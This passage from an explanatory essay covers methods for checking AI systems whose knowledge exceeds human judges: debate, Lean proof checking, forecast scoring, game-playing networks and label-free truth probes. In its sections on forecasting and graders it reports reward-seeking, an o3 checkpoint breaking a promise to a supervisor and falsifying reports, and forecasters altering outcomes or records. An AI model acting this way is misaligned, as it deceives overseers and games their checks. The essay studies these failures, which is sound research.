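Debate is meant to have human judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to it. Across the human experiments, 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one.

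Reading the debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some cases and the false one in others, made no significant difference. When groups combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real gains for people who started out misinformed. But random guessing between two statements is right 50% of the time, so a single judge's verdict after a debate is still a poor training signal.

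The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Larger panels of AI judges did no better. In panels of copies of the same model, a lone correct judge gave up its answer more often than a lone incorrect judge corrected its own. This points to the risk of shared errors, which adding more judges can't average out. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that a more varied jury might reduce this risk.

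### Conditions in place of a threshold

Neither family fully removes the distinction between human-level and superhuman tasks. Peer prediction's procedure comes closer, because the expert does the same calculation whether or not anyone could answer the question. Its results should carry over to harder questions only if the participants' errors remain varied, and the experiments give some reason to doubt that these errors are varied even on general-knowledge questions.

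Debate requires a judge who can reliably settle simple claims and resist persuasion, and a question with a stable argument that ends in such claims. These two conditions replace the distinction between human and superhuman ability, and they improve on asking the judge to assess the whole answer. Researchers can already test judges on simple claims, and many superhuman conclusions may have stable arguments of this kind, but no one can tell in advance which ones do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even honest debaters can pursue hidden aims by disclosing information that developers would rather keep out of the transcript.

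A peer-prediction score for the new compound would be least informative if all the models had learned the same assumption from the same toxicology papers. A debate could expose that assumption, since one debater would gain by attacking it. The judge would then have to decide whether similar compounds are a good enough guide to the new one, and might share the models' assumption.

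## Formal proofs and observed outcomes as judges

The theory behind debate treats the judge as a fast algorithm that makes no mistakes. For mathematical proofs, developers can use a real algorithm of this kind. A proof checker such as Lean applies the same fixed rules to every step, whether the proof comes from a first-year student or a system that no mathematician can keep up with. Observed outcomes can sometimes serve as the judge too. If a model forecasts that a clinical trial will find liver damage, the trial's result shows whether the forecast was right, and nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

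### How a proof checker decides

An author using Lean writes both the statement and its proof as computer code. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then uses basic logical axioms to check that the proof has no gaps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Suppose Lean's library already contains a proof that every multiple of 4 is even, and an earlier line proves that 12 is a multiple of 4. The kernel will accept "12 is even" because a general statement applies to each particular case. It will reject an attempt to derive "13 is even" from those same two proofs, however well the author argues for it.

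A model trained against the kernel therefore gets no reward for tone or confidence. The kernel rejects every invalid proof, even one that would convince every human reader. Rejection is less informative than approval, since a statement can be true even if one attempted proof of it fails.

All this assumes that the kernel has no bugs, and a more able author is more likely to find one. Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks made on the day of the announcement. All 175,187 files of the proof compiled, and two independently written kernels accepted all of it. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms. An author free to add axioms could add the theorem as one. According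 to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers that confirmed the proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

The same rules apply to work by human experts. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians proved it in some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The classification held up. Most of the problems found in the published arguments were minor, such as errors in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial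 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses a different approach.

### What a person still has to read

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria for accepting such a proof.

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
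2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Programs can check the last three. Checking the first requires people who understand both number theory and Lean, and such people had vetted the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The communities also put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions, so nothing in Alpöge's 17 million lines could change what the theorem means, and nobody had to read those lines to know what they prove.

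A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how small the human part can be. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of Claude agents proved this in Lean in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's technical account, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A mistake in an intermediate statement could waste effort, but it couldn't make Lean accept a false final theorem.

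The classification is harder to read because its statement mentions 16 infinite families of "groups of Lie type" and 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, all of which need definitions. If somebody defined a sporadic group as any finite simple group outside the infinite families, the theorem would be true by definition, and Lean would accept a very short proof that taught mathematicians nothing.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

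A certificate from Lean establishes that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, warns that the statement may not mean what its author thinks, which is a specification error. Suppose a developer wants a program to sort lists, and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

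Some errors are harder to see. If a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the author declares both numbers as natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something other than what the author intended.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, meaning that equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. The proof came as 1,147 written pages and about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists who assessed it did not claim to fully understand the written version. A computer had checked the logic, so they only had to find out whether the theorem was really about Yang–Mills theory. *Proof by OpenAI of the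 existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish this. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post written just after the committee released the code, disputes their reading. It objects that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. The dispute is about what the theorem amounts to, which a proof checker can't settle. It isn't due to a lack of expertise, since Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description, sits on the committee.

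A certificate also doesn't cover what a model writes in ordinary language about its proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example involving the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user's proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When the user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the certificate appeared to confirm the user's faulty argument.

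Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. The researchers don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The theorem holds either way, but a mathematician who reuses a step from the paper is relying on a model's account of its reasoning, which nobody has checked by machine.

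To check the translation too, a program would have to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which Bastounis and colleagues prove is, in general, harder than any computational problem. Their result concerns the worst case across all possible texts, and people can still agree on what a short statement like Fermat's means. For now, the kernel checks the proofs and people have to verify that the statements are faithful, as described in Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI systems have translated into Lean.

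### From a theorem to the question people asked

Even a correctly understood theorem may not answer the question that motivated it. In November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by a research version of Claude on lattice problems, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* notes that the company also released Lean versions of the main claims. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods once the keys are large enough.

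Banks and governments needed cryptographers to judge whether their encryption is safe with the keys they actually use. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that an outside panel found the attack far slower than existing ones at practical sizes. The panel also expected the attack to improve, and said the main question was whether improvements could ever reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. Lean can't check an answer to that question, because it would be a forecast.

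Formal proof is easier to apply to software, because a program is already a formal object. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process in which tools translate working cryptographic code into Lean, libraries of mathematical definitions supply the properties to prove, and AI systems help complete the proofs. Cryptography suits this process because its functions have exact definitions. Even here, a proof guarantees only the stated property under the stated conditions. For example, a proof that a program never crashes on inputs of up to 1,000 bytes does not cover longer inputs.

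The question about the new compound has no formal statement. A chemist could write down a mathematical model of the liver, and an AI system might prove that the compound does no damage in that model. But people would still have to measure real livers to find out whether they behave like the model.

### Scoring forecasts by what happens

Some results can be judged by measurement alone. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, contrasts two kinds of attack that Claude found. One broke a weakened version of the HAWK signature scheme in a few hours, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. The other was a subtler speed-up that nobody could confirm this way. A Lean proof could help confirm the speed-up, but people would have to check the statement it proves.

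*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) groups a proof checker's acceptance with other signals from a model's environment, such as the result of running a program or the winner of a game. Developers can use all of these as training rewards without asking a person to judge each attempt, although people may have made the rules or the environment.

Forecasts need a little more care, because a single outcome doesn't show whether a probability was right. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is one example:

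score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a six-month trial of a compound will find liver damage. If the trial finds damage, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49.

To see why the rule is proper, let q be the probability that the forecaster believes. The expected score is

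q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q. With q = 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 raises it to 0.30. If the score were instead the plain distance between p and o, the honest forecast would have an expected score of 0.42 and the exaggerated one 0.30, so a forecaster would do best by always claiming certainty.

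A developer can train on this score by collecting questions whose answers became known only after the cutoff date of the model's training text, having the model give a probability for each, and rewarding low scores. The model must also be unable to find the answers by searching, or the score will measure how well it looks things up.

Observed outcomes can distinguish ARC's two reporters when human labels can't. Suppose toxicologists put the chance of damage at 10%, while the model's knowledge of chemistry implies 70%. Training on the toxicologists' labels would reward a model for saying 10%. If 70% is right, scoring against the trial's result gives the human simulator, which says 10%, an expected Brier score of 0.57. The direct translator, which says 70%, gets 0.21, and lower is better. Luo and colleagues' neuroscience experiment similarly scored predictions against published findings.

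### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Small differences in skill take many outcomes to detect. Suppose the true chance of damage is 70% for every compound, and one model says 70% while another says 60%. Their expected scores differ by 0.01, and that difference would reach twice its standard error after about 340 independent trials. A developer might manage this with six-month trials, but with ten-year trials the model would be long out of date.

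Some outcomes are never observed because people act on the forecast. A company that drops every compound its model classifies as harmful will test only the others. If the model wrongly classifies 30 safe compounds as harmful, those tests won't reveal the errors. The company could test a few of the rejected compounds on cell cultures, but it couldn't reasonably give them to people.

The forecaster can also change the outcome. In the formula above, even the best forecast has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and 0 for one that is certain. A model that could make the event certain would therefore improve its score. For example, a model that predicts a drug's sales and also writes the advertising would score better if it made the sales match its prediction. This is why Bengio and colleagues don't want Scientist AI's training to reward predictions for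 their effects.

People must also decide what counts as the outcome, which is another specification. "Liver damage" might mean a raised enzyme level in a blood test or it might mean liver failure, and a model could predict the first well and the second badly. If a developer uses six-month blood tests because ten years is too long to wait, toxicologists have to judge how well those tests predict the ten-year outcome, and their judgement is limited by their expertise.

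Finally, the score depends on a record of what happened, which a capable system might be able to alter. In ARC's imaginary vault, a thief could swap the diamond for a fake and the predictor could still score perfectly, because the camera footage would match its predictions.

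## Models trained beyond human text

Even if developers train a language model on proofs and outcomes instead of human verdicts, the model will still have started from human text. Programs that learn a board game by playing against themselves don't start from human text, so Christiano, replying to Burns, asked whether truth-finding methods would work on Go programs. Burns agreed that this was worth testing and was already thinking about it.

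### What self-play removes

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, starts from the rules of chess and an untrained network. It plays against itself, searching through possible continuations to choose each move. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the result of each game. These data contain no human opinions, so representing what a person would say about a position would not improve the network's predictions.

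A network trained on human games benefits from representing the people who played them. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a language model that learned chess by predicting the next character in game records. A linear probe on its activations could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, much better than a probe on an untrained network could. The model had apparently learned to estimate a player's skill because weak and strong players choose different moves.

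Models trained by self-play also have knowledge that isn't tied to language. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs each question written out with both answers, but a Go network takes only board positions as input. A researcher could show it the positions after two possible moves. One move is usually better, and the researcher doesn't need to know which, so the two positions can replace the yes and no versions of a question. The researcher could check the probe's answers by having a much stronger program play on from both positions.

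Even with human opinion removed, the search might find a feature other than the truth. "This move captures more stones" is usually true for one board and false for the other, just like "this is the better move". The test would also be easier than the problem Burns cared about, because a Go network already outputs its estimate of who is winning. A probe would be most useful for questions the network was never trained to answer, and people would have to ask those in human terms.

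### What researchers have found in game-playing networks

No one appears to have published a test of a label-free truth probe on a Go or chess network. Researchers have mostly looked for particular concepts in these networks, often using human labels.

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) describes linear probes trained on 10,000 Go games with human comments. The probes predict from a network's activations whether a comment would mention a term such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. They found such concepts both in a network trained to imitate moves and in one trained by reinforcement learning. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could also recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. So people can connect some of what a network has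 learned to human language after training, at least for ideas they already have words for.

Other work relies less on labels. The AlphaZero study also used an unsupervised method that breaks activations into a small number of factors, several of which people could interpret. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) found interpretable channels that persist through the layers of Leela Zero, an open-source Go network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues' *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* found representations of the best future moves in the chess network Leela Chess Zero, and in some positions these were crucial to the network's choice. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which cites the CCS paper, found features linked to a chess network's plans, though a person still helped to explore and interpret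 them.

These studies are evidence that game-playing networks contain structure people can interpret. They don't test whether a label-free method can identify the answer a network has computed when people can't answer the question themselves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The closest thing to Christiano's test is in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for chess ideas that people didn't have and taught the ones they found to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

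"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" first tests whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games don't. It compares the network's activations on about 17,000 positions from human games with those on the same number from AlphaZero's own games, counting how many independent directions each set covers. In one late layer, human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269. The difference is modest, but it suggests that new concepts might be found in the directions that human games don't cover.

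The method for finding a concept has five steps.

1. Choose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagree about the best move. These are likely to involve something the program learned late.
2. Run AlphaZero's search and record the line of play it prefers, along with some inferior lines.
3. Find a direction v along which the preferred line scores higher than the inferior ones at every step compared. Favour directions that use few of the network's activations.
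4. Test whether the concept is teachable. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely finds the right move in positions involving the concept, train it on some of these positions, and test it on others.
5. Test whether the concept is new. Keep v only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct it better than directions from human games do.

For the third step, suppose a network has only three activations, which are (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) on the preferred line and (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) on an inferior one. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives the two lines scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so it meets the condition using only one activation.

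*unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* points out that this method, like CCS, extracts directions from contrast pairs. But CCS has no indication of which member of a pair is true, whereas AlphaZero's search indicates which line is better. The third step uses no human labels. The fifth step deliberately distinguishes between human and superhuman knowledge, because the aim was to find knowledge that people lacked.

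Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both tests. Without being told what the concepts were, each grandmaster then tried puzzles based on three or four of those that passed, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
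| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 later. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king. This let White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

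Schut and colleagues fairly call the study a proof of concept. The sample of four grandmasters is very small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general. All four studied the solutions, so the effect of practice alone is unknown. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, but this is less of a problem in chess than it would be in medicine, because AlphaZero's results show that its moves are good.

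The study is still the best evidence that a search without human labels can find knowledge people lack. It supports Burns on that point but also illustrates Burns's worry that superhuman knowledge may have no connection to language. The method produced directions and example positions, and the grandmasters learned from the examples. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concepts in words but warned that their descriptions might not capture the concepts. They noted that any description will resemble ideas people already have, and that a new concept may need a new word. Someone who wants to know whether a compound is safe can't use a direction in a network's activations as an answer until somebody works out what the direction means.

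### Whether reinforcement learning exceeds the base model

Language models trained on checkable tasks fall between a base model and AlphaZero. They first learn from human text, then attempt problems in mathematics or programming. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training makes rewarded attempts more likely. If this teaches the model new ways to reason, as self-play did in chess, its knowledge could come to differ greatly from what it learned from human text. If it only makes the model use its existing abilities more often, much of that earlier knowledge should remain.

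Researchers have tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A on 30% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, the model solves A on 90% of its attempts and never solves B.

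| Attempts per problem | Base model's average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for somebody who asks once, but it can solve only one of the two problems, while the base model can solve both.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems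 from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

A base model might have reached some correct answers by luck, since the answer to a mathematics problem can be short. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it could solve. On one set of school problems, the base model had written at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation for correct solutions in programming, where code has to pass every test.

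Yue and colleagues also checked, on only two problems, whether the base model was already likely to write solutions like the trained model's, and it looked like it was. In contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems the small model could solve. They concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't give models fundamentally new reasoning, but left open whether much more training would change this.

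*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a way to train a model past the limit of its base model. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This improved results at both one attempt and 256 attempts on models from three families. The method does exceed the base model, but the teacher supplies the new reasoning and reinforcement learning consolidates it. The result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found about learning from a stronger model, and it doesn't show that rewards alone would be enough to exceed the base model.

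The mathematical results of 2026 make the dispute less important in practice. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting them all right is about 2 in 10^46, so no realistic number of attempts would produce the proof. If training raises the success rate to 99.9% per step, the chance becomes 37%. Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do can therefore lead to conclusions that no person and no base model would have reached.

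The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude shows that a trained model can help reach a conclusion that people had been unable to reach since 1859. In mathematics, one can no longer claim that a model's origins in human text limit it to human-level conclusions. The proof doesn't settle where the ability came from, including whether rewards alone create new kinds of reasoning, because the model worked with a mathematician and a proof checker, and its developer had trained it in several ways. Nobody can sample its base model often enough to make the comparison that Yue and colleagues made on school problems.

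### What the grader will accept

Training on checkable tasks also changes which truth-like features are useful to a model. A base model benefits from representing what people would say, while a model in reinforcement learning benefits from representing what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will accept. What the grader will accept has the logical consistency that CCS looks for, since a grader that accepts "yes" to a question will normally reject "no". The table compares this feature with the truth and with expert opinion.

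| Statement | Is it true? | Would experts accept it? | Would the grader accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surprising but correct answer, scored against an answer key | Yes | No | Yes |
| "This program works", when it passes weak tests but fails on other inputs | No | No, if they read the code | Yes |
| "The new compound is safe", scored by toxicologists who go by similar compounds | Nobody knows | Yes | Yes |

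Training rewards the model for the surprising answer, which is true but contradicts human opinion, and for the faulty program, which the grader accepts even though it is wrong. A model trained on both would do best by predicting the grader's judgment, since that earns full reward in either case.

This weakens the test Burns proposed for the last bit of information. A developer was supposed to pick the feature that stays confident on questions where people have no view. But a grader has to score every answer, and a model may have learned what those scores depend on. The grader feature could then also be confident on those questions, and the developer might mistake it for the model's own conclusion.

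In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, measured how much models' behaviour depends on what they believe about the grader. They changed the models' beliefs by further training rather than by stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

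1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often each uses double quotation marks.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

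gap = rate when the grader wants double marks − rate when leadership wants them

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points, and the model favours the grader. A gap near zero means it favours neither. The two must have opposing preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes earlier trials in which the documents gave only one preference and models inferred that everyone else shared it.

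To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less.

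Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty by measuring how often the model broke a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
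| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents. Telling it that leadership wanted honesty made little difference, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

These versions had no safety training, so the figures may not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment also measured only behaviour and did not look for a grader feature in the activations. Højmark and colleagues cite separate evidence that models have such a feature, from Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5. That model's activations differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit for reward, and the difference grew during training. Pushing the activations against the model's representation of the grader changed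 its behaviour and lowered its reward. A linear probe can therefore read at least some of what a model represents about its grader, so a label-free search could plausibly find that representation by mistake, though this is untested for CCS.

### Less human opinion and less human language

The importance of Christiano's reservation about human-level text depends on how far later training moves a model from its starting point. If Yue and colleagues' findings hold for the largest models, later training does not move them very far. Such a model would keep its representation of what people would say, but its knowledge would also stay connected to ordinary language. A label-free search would then face much the same problem as in a base model, except that it could also mistake the model's representation of what the grader would accept for what the model knows.

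If training moves the model further from human text, its tendency to follow human opinion should weaken wherever doing so lowers its reward. A model that repeats a mistake shared by all experts gets no reward on a problem with a correct answer key. This favours Burns, but only for subjects with many checkable answers. The same model could stop making human errors in mathematics but keep making them in toxicology, where training has had few chances to correct them.

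The connection to language may weaken too. This was Christiano's main concern, especially for models that no longer have human text anchoring their beliefs. Rewarding the final answer doesn't require a model to represent its intermediate conclusions in terms of whether English sentences are true or false, and AlphaZero never needed to. Language models have more reason to, because developers pose their problems in words and the models usually write out their reasoning. That reason applies to the ideas a model needs to read a problem and state an answer, but it may not apply to everything the model works out in between.

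Developers are also automating more of the training. Yang and colleagues describe a progression from people judging every attempt to an ideal system in which the model, its tasks and its rewards develop together. They warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence, and that models and graders could adapt to each other while results stop improving by any outside standard.

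The reservation about human-level text weakens as this kind of training increases, but picking out the truth gets no easier, and in one respect it gets harder. Developers can check whether a feature tracks what people think by asking people a new question and comparing their answers with the feature. The same check may not be possible for a feature that tracks what a grader would accept, because that may have no definite answer on a question that no grader was built to score.

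Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of compounds and scores its predictions against six-month blood tests. Training would tend to move the model away from the toxicologists' assumption about similar compounds wherever the tests contradict it. Researchers who search the model's activations for whether the new compound is safe over ten years might then find its prediction of the six-month blood test instead.

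## Testing a method where no human knows the answer

Researchers looking for a model's estimate of a compound's ten-year safety might instead find its prediction of a six-month blood test. They might never notice the mistake, because the two features could give nearly the same answers on compounds whose long-term effects people already know. People may therefore still need labels to decide whether to trust a method that trains without them.

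Researchers usually use labels earlier as well, because the easy way to choose a layer to probe, a direction for the probe or a time to stop training is to see which option scores best on labelled questions.

### From known questions to unknown ones

The inference from human-level success to superhuman success goes like this:

1. The method is accurate on questions whose answers people know.
2. It takes no human answers as input, so it runs the same steps on questions whose answers nobody knows.
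3. Whatever made the truth easy to find on the known questions also holds on the unknown ones.
4. So the method is accurate on the unknown ones too.

The third premise is the hard one to check, because test sets are built from questions people can answer, and those are not a random sample of all questions.

Suppose well-informed people are right about 98% of the test questions, which have known answers, but would be right about only 60% of the questions with unknown answers. A method that finds human opinion would then score 98% on the test and 60% on the unknown questions. A method that finds the model's own conclusions might score 95% on both. A developer who chooses by test score would pick the first method, even though the second is more accurate on the unknown questions.

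### Stress tests for the third premise

The banana and Alice experiments showed that an artificial distraction can violate the third premise. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried to violate it in more realistic ways. They argued that the usual benchmarks are too easy because no feature is more salient than truth, the training examples contain equal numbers of true and false answers, and every question has a definite answer.

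Each method could draw on a base model, a hard set of questions without labels and an easy set with labels. The hard questions were ones people can answer, so Canavan and colleagues could score the results on held-out examples. They compared these methods:

| Method | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting, or prompting with randomly labelled examples | No correct answers (baselines) |
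| Bootstrapping | The model's own earlier answers to the hard questions |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and the first principal component | Activations on the unlabelled hard questions |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled statements that one number is larger than another |
| Combined probe | The CCS loss on the hard set plus labelled errors on the easy set |
| Ensembles | 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, weighted by agreement with one another or by success on the easy set |
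| Labelled probes and prompts | Correct answers to the hard questions (ceilings) |

The label-free probes had some help from labels. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS did best on ordinary arithmetic, and they chose whichever orientation of each label-free probe scored better. A developer would have neither advantage on questions whose answers are unknown.

**Features more salient than truth.** The model saw two solutions to a school arithmetic problem, one right and one wrong, and had to identify the right one. One version of the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This sycophancy cue reduced accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion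 is more salient to the model. Cluster normalization, the fix that Laurito and colleagues had proposed, did not appreciably change the sycophancy results.

Another test used political statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. These distractions were already in the data rather than planted, and stating the question plainly didn't eliminate their influence.

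Someone looking for rare failures will have mostly successes to train on. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct arithmetic solutions in the training set from none to all. As expected, CCS and the principal-component probe did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set, but with only wrong solutions they did at least as well as with a balanced set.

That is surprising because, by the formula given earlier, normalization should remove all the truth-related variation whether the solutions are all right or all wrong. The formula evidently leaves something out, and the experiment doesn't show what.

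The other test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method scored above 0.75 AUROC except the easy-to-hard probe, which is not trained on the unbalanced set. It scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

Scores were already low with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as answer length.

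**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed arithmetic with value statements, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would be confident about the arithmetic and give the value statements scores near the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

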